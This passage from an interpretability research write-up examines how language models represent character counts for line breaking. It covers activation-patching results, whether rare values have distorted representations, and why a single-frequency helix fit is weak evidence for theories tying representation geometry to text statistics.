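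A further patching test supports this explanation. Todd and colleagues found the directions in which geometric supervision had changed the activations at layer 5 the most, and copied over different numbers of them:

| Directions copied | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | All 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (characters) | 16.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 |

At layer 5, copying the 16 most changed directions makes the model worse than it was originally, and even copying 1,024 gives only 68% of the improvement, so the useful changes are spread over many directions. At layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions lowers the error to about 9.3, perhaps because the model has by then turned the better count into a more compact signal about where the line should end.

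Given these results, the experiment shows that training a model to represent the count more clearly improves its line breaks, but not that the model needs a helix.

### Are rare values more distorted?

The original model makes its largest errors on wide lines. Todd and colleagues suggest this may be because text shapes the geometry of representations, so values that are rare in training have the most distorted representations.

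The theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't predict this without an extra assumption. *M*\* compares co-occurrence with chance, so a word's own frequency cancels out. Sampling noise could still distort rare values, because the count for a pair expected to occur 100 times is typically off by about 10%, compared with about 1% for a pair expected to occur 10,000 times. But common values, such as the heavily covered years around the world wars, can be distorted too.

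Other research gives mixed evidence on the effects of frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews several studies that found such effects. Among them, Merullo and colleagues found that models represent a factual relation linearly only if its subjects and objects occur together often enough in the training text, and Razeghi and colleagues found that models do better on arithmetic with common numbers. But *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for common numbers in models that turn texts into vectors, though it inferred how common each number was from the length of its embedding vector.

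Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, found that activations for rarer numbers form tighter clusters. He placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences and measured how much each number's activations varied between sentences in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. This variation increased with the number's frequency, with a correlation of about 0.84. Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. This may not carry over to character counts, because almost any word can appear at count 100. His result also concerns the scatter around each mean, and the means could still be out of place.

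The line-breaking experiment can't settle the question because Todd and colleagues didn't measure how common each count or line width is in Llama's training text. High counts must be rarer than low ones, since a line that reaches 100 characters has already passed 50. But high counts also involve more accumulated error in estimating token lengths, and longer lines allow larger mistakes, since a break on a 20-character line can't come more than 20 characters early. The poor fit above 150 isn't evidence of rarity either, because the probes and the period were chosen for shorter lines.

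Line widths would allow a better test of the rare-value hypothesis, because a wider line can be more common than a narrower one. If 80-character lines are more common in the training text than 65-character lines, the hypothesis predicts a smaller error at 80 than expected from the general trend with width. Pythia would suit this test because its training text, the Pile, was released publicly, so researchers could count its line widths.

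### The waves a helix leaves out

Even a perfect fit to this helix would be weak evidence for the theory that text statistics produce the curve. The helix has only one frequency, which Todd and colleagues took from the model itself. The theory's most specific predictions are about how the frequencies and sizes of successive waves relate to each other, and a single frequency can't test those.

The probes make the fit even less informative. The first three components of a random walk are waves with half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles. A new calculation shows that weighted sums of these waves can reproduce 99% of the variance of a helix that makes exactly one turn over the range of counts. Linear probes could therefore find a nearly perfect helix in almost any smooth curve whose three slowest waves are strong enough to read. The probes also rescale the waves, which removes the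 differences in size that the theory predicts.

The missing waves could matter for precision even though they have little variance. Faster waves are smaller but change more from one count to the next. For an exponential kernel with a very long correlation length, these effects cancel exactly, so each component contributes equally to the average squared distance between neighbouring counts. Of the first six components, 4 to 6 would have only 9% of the variance but contribute half of the squared distance. Gurnee and colleagues found the more complex twist in Claude 3.5 Haiku in these three components.

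A more direct experiment would train the model towards a curve made of six waves, with amplitudes set by a kernel measured in text, and compare the results with training towards curves that combine the same waves in different proportions. Adding waves might not help, since supervising more than six frequencies worked less well than supervising one in the months experiment.
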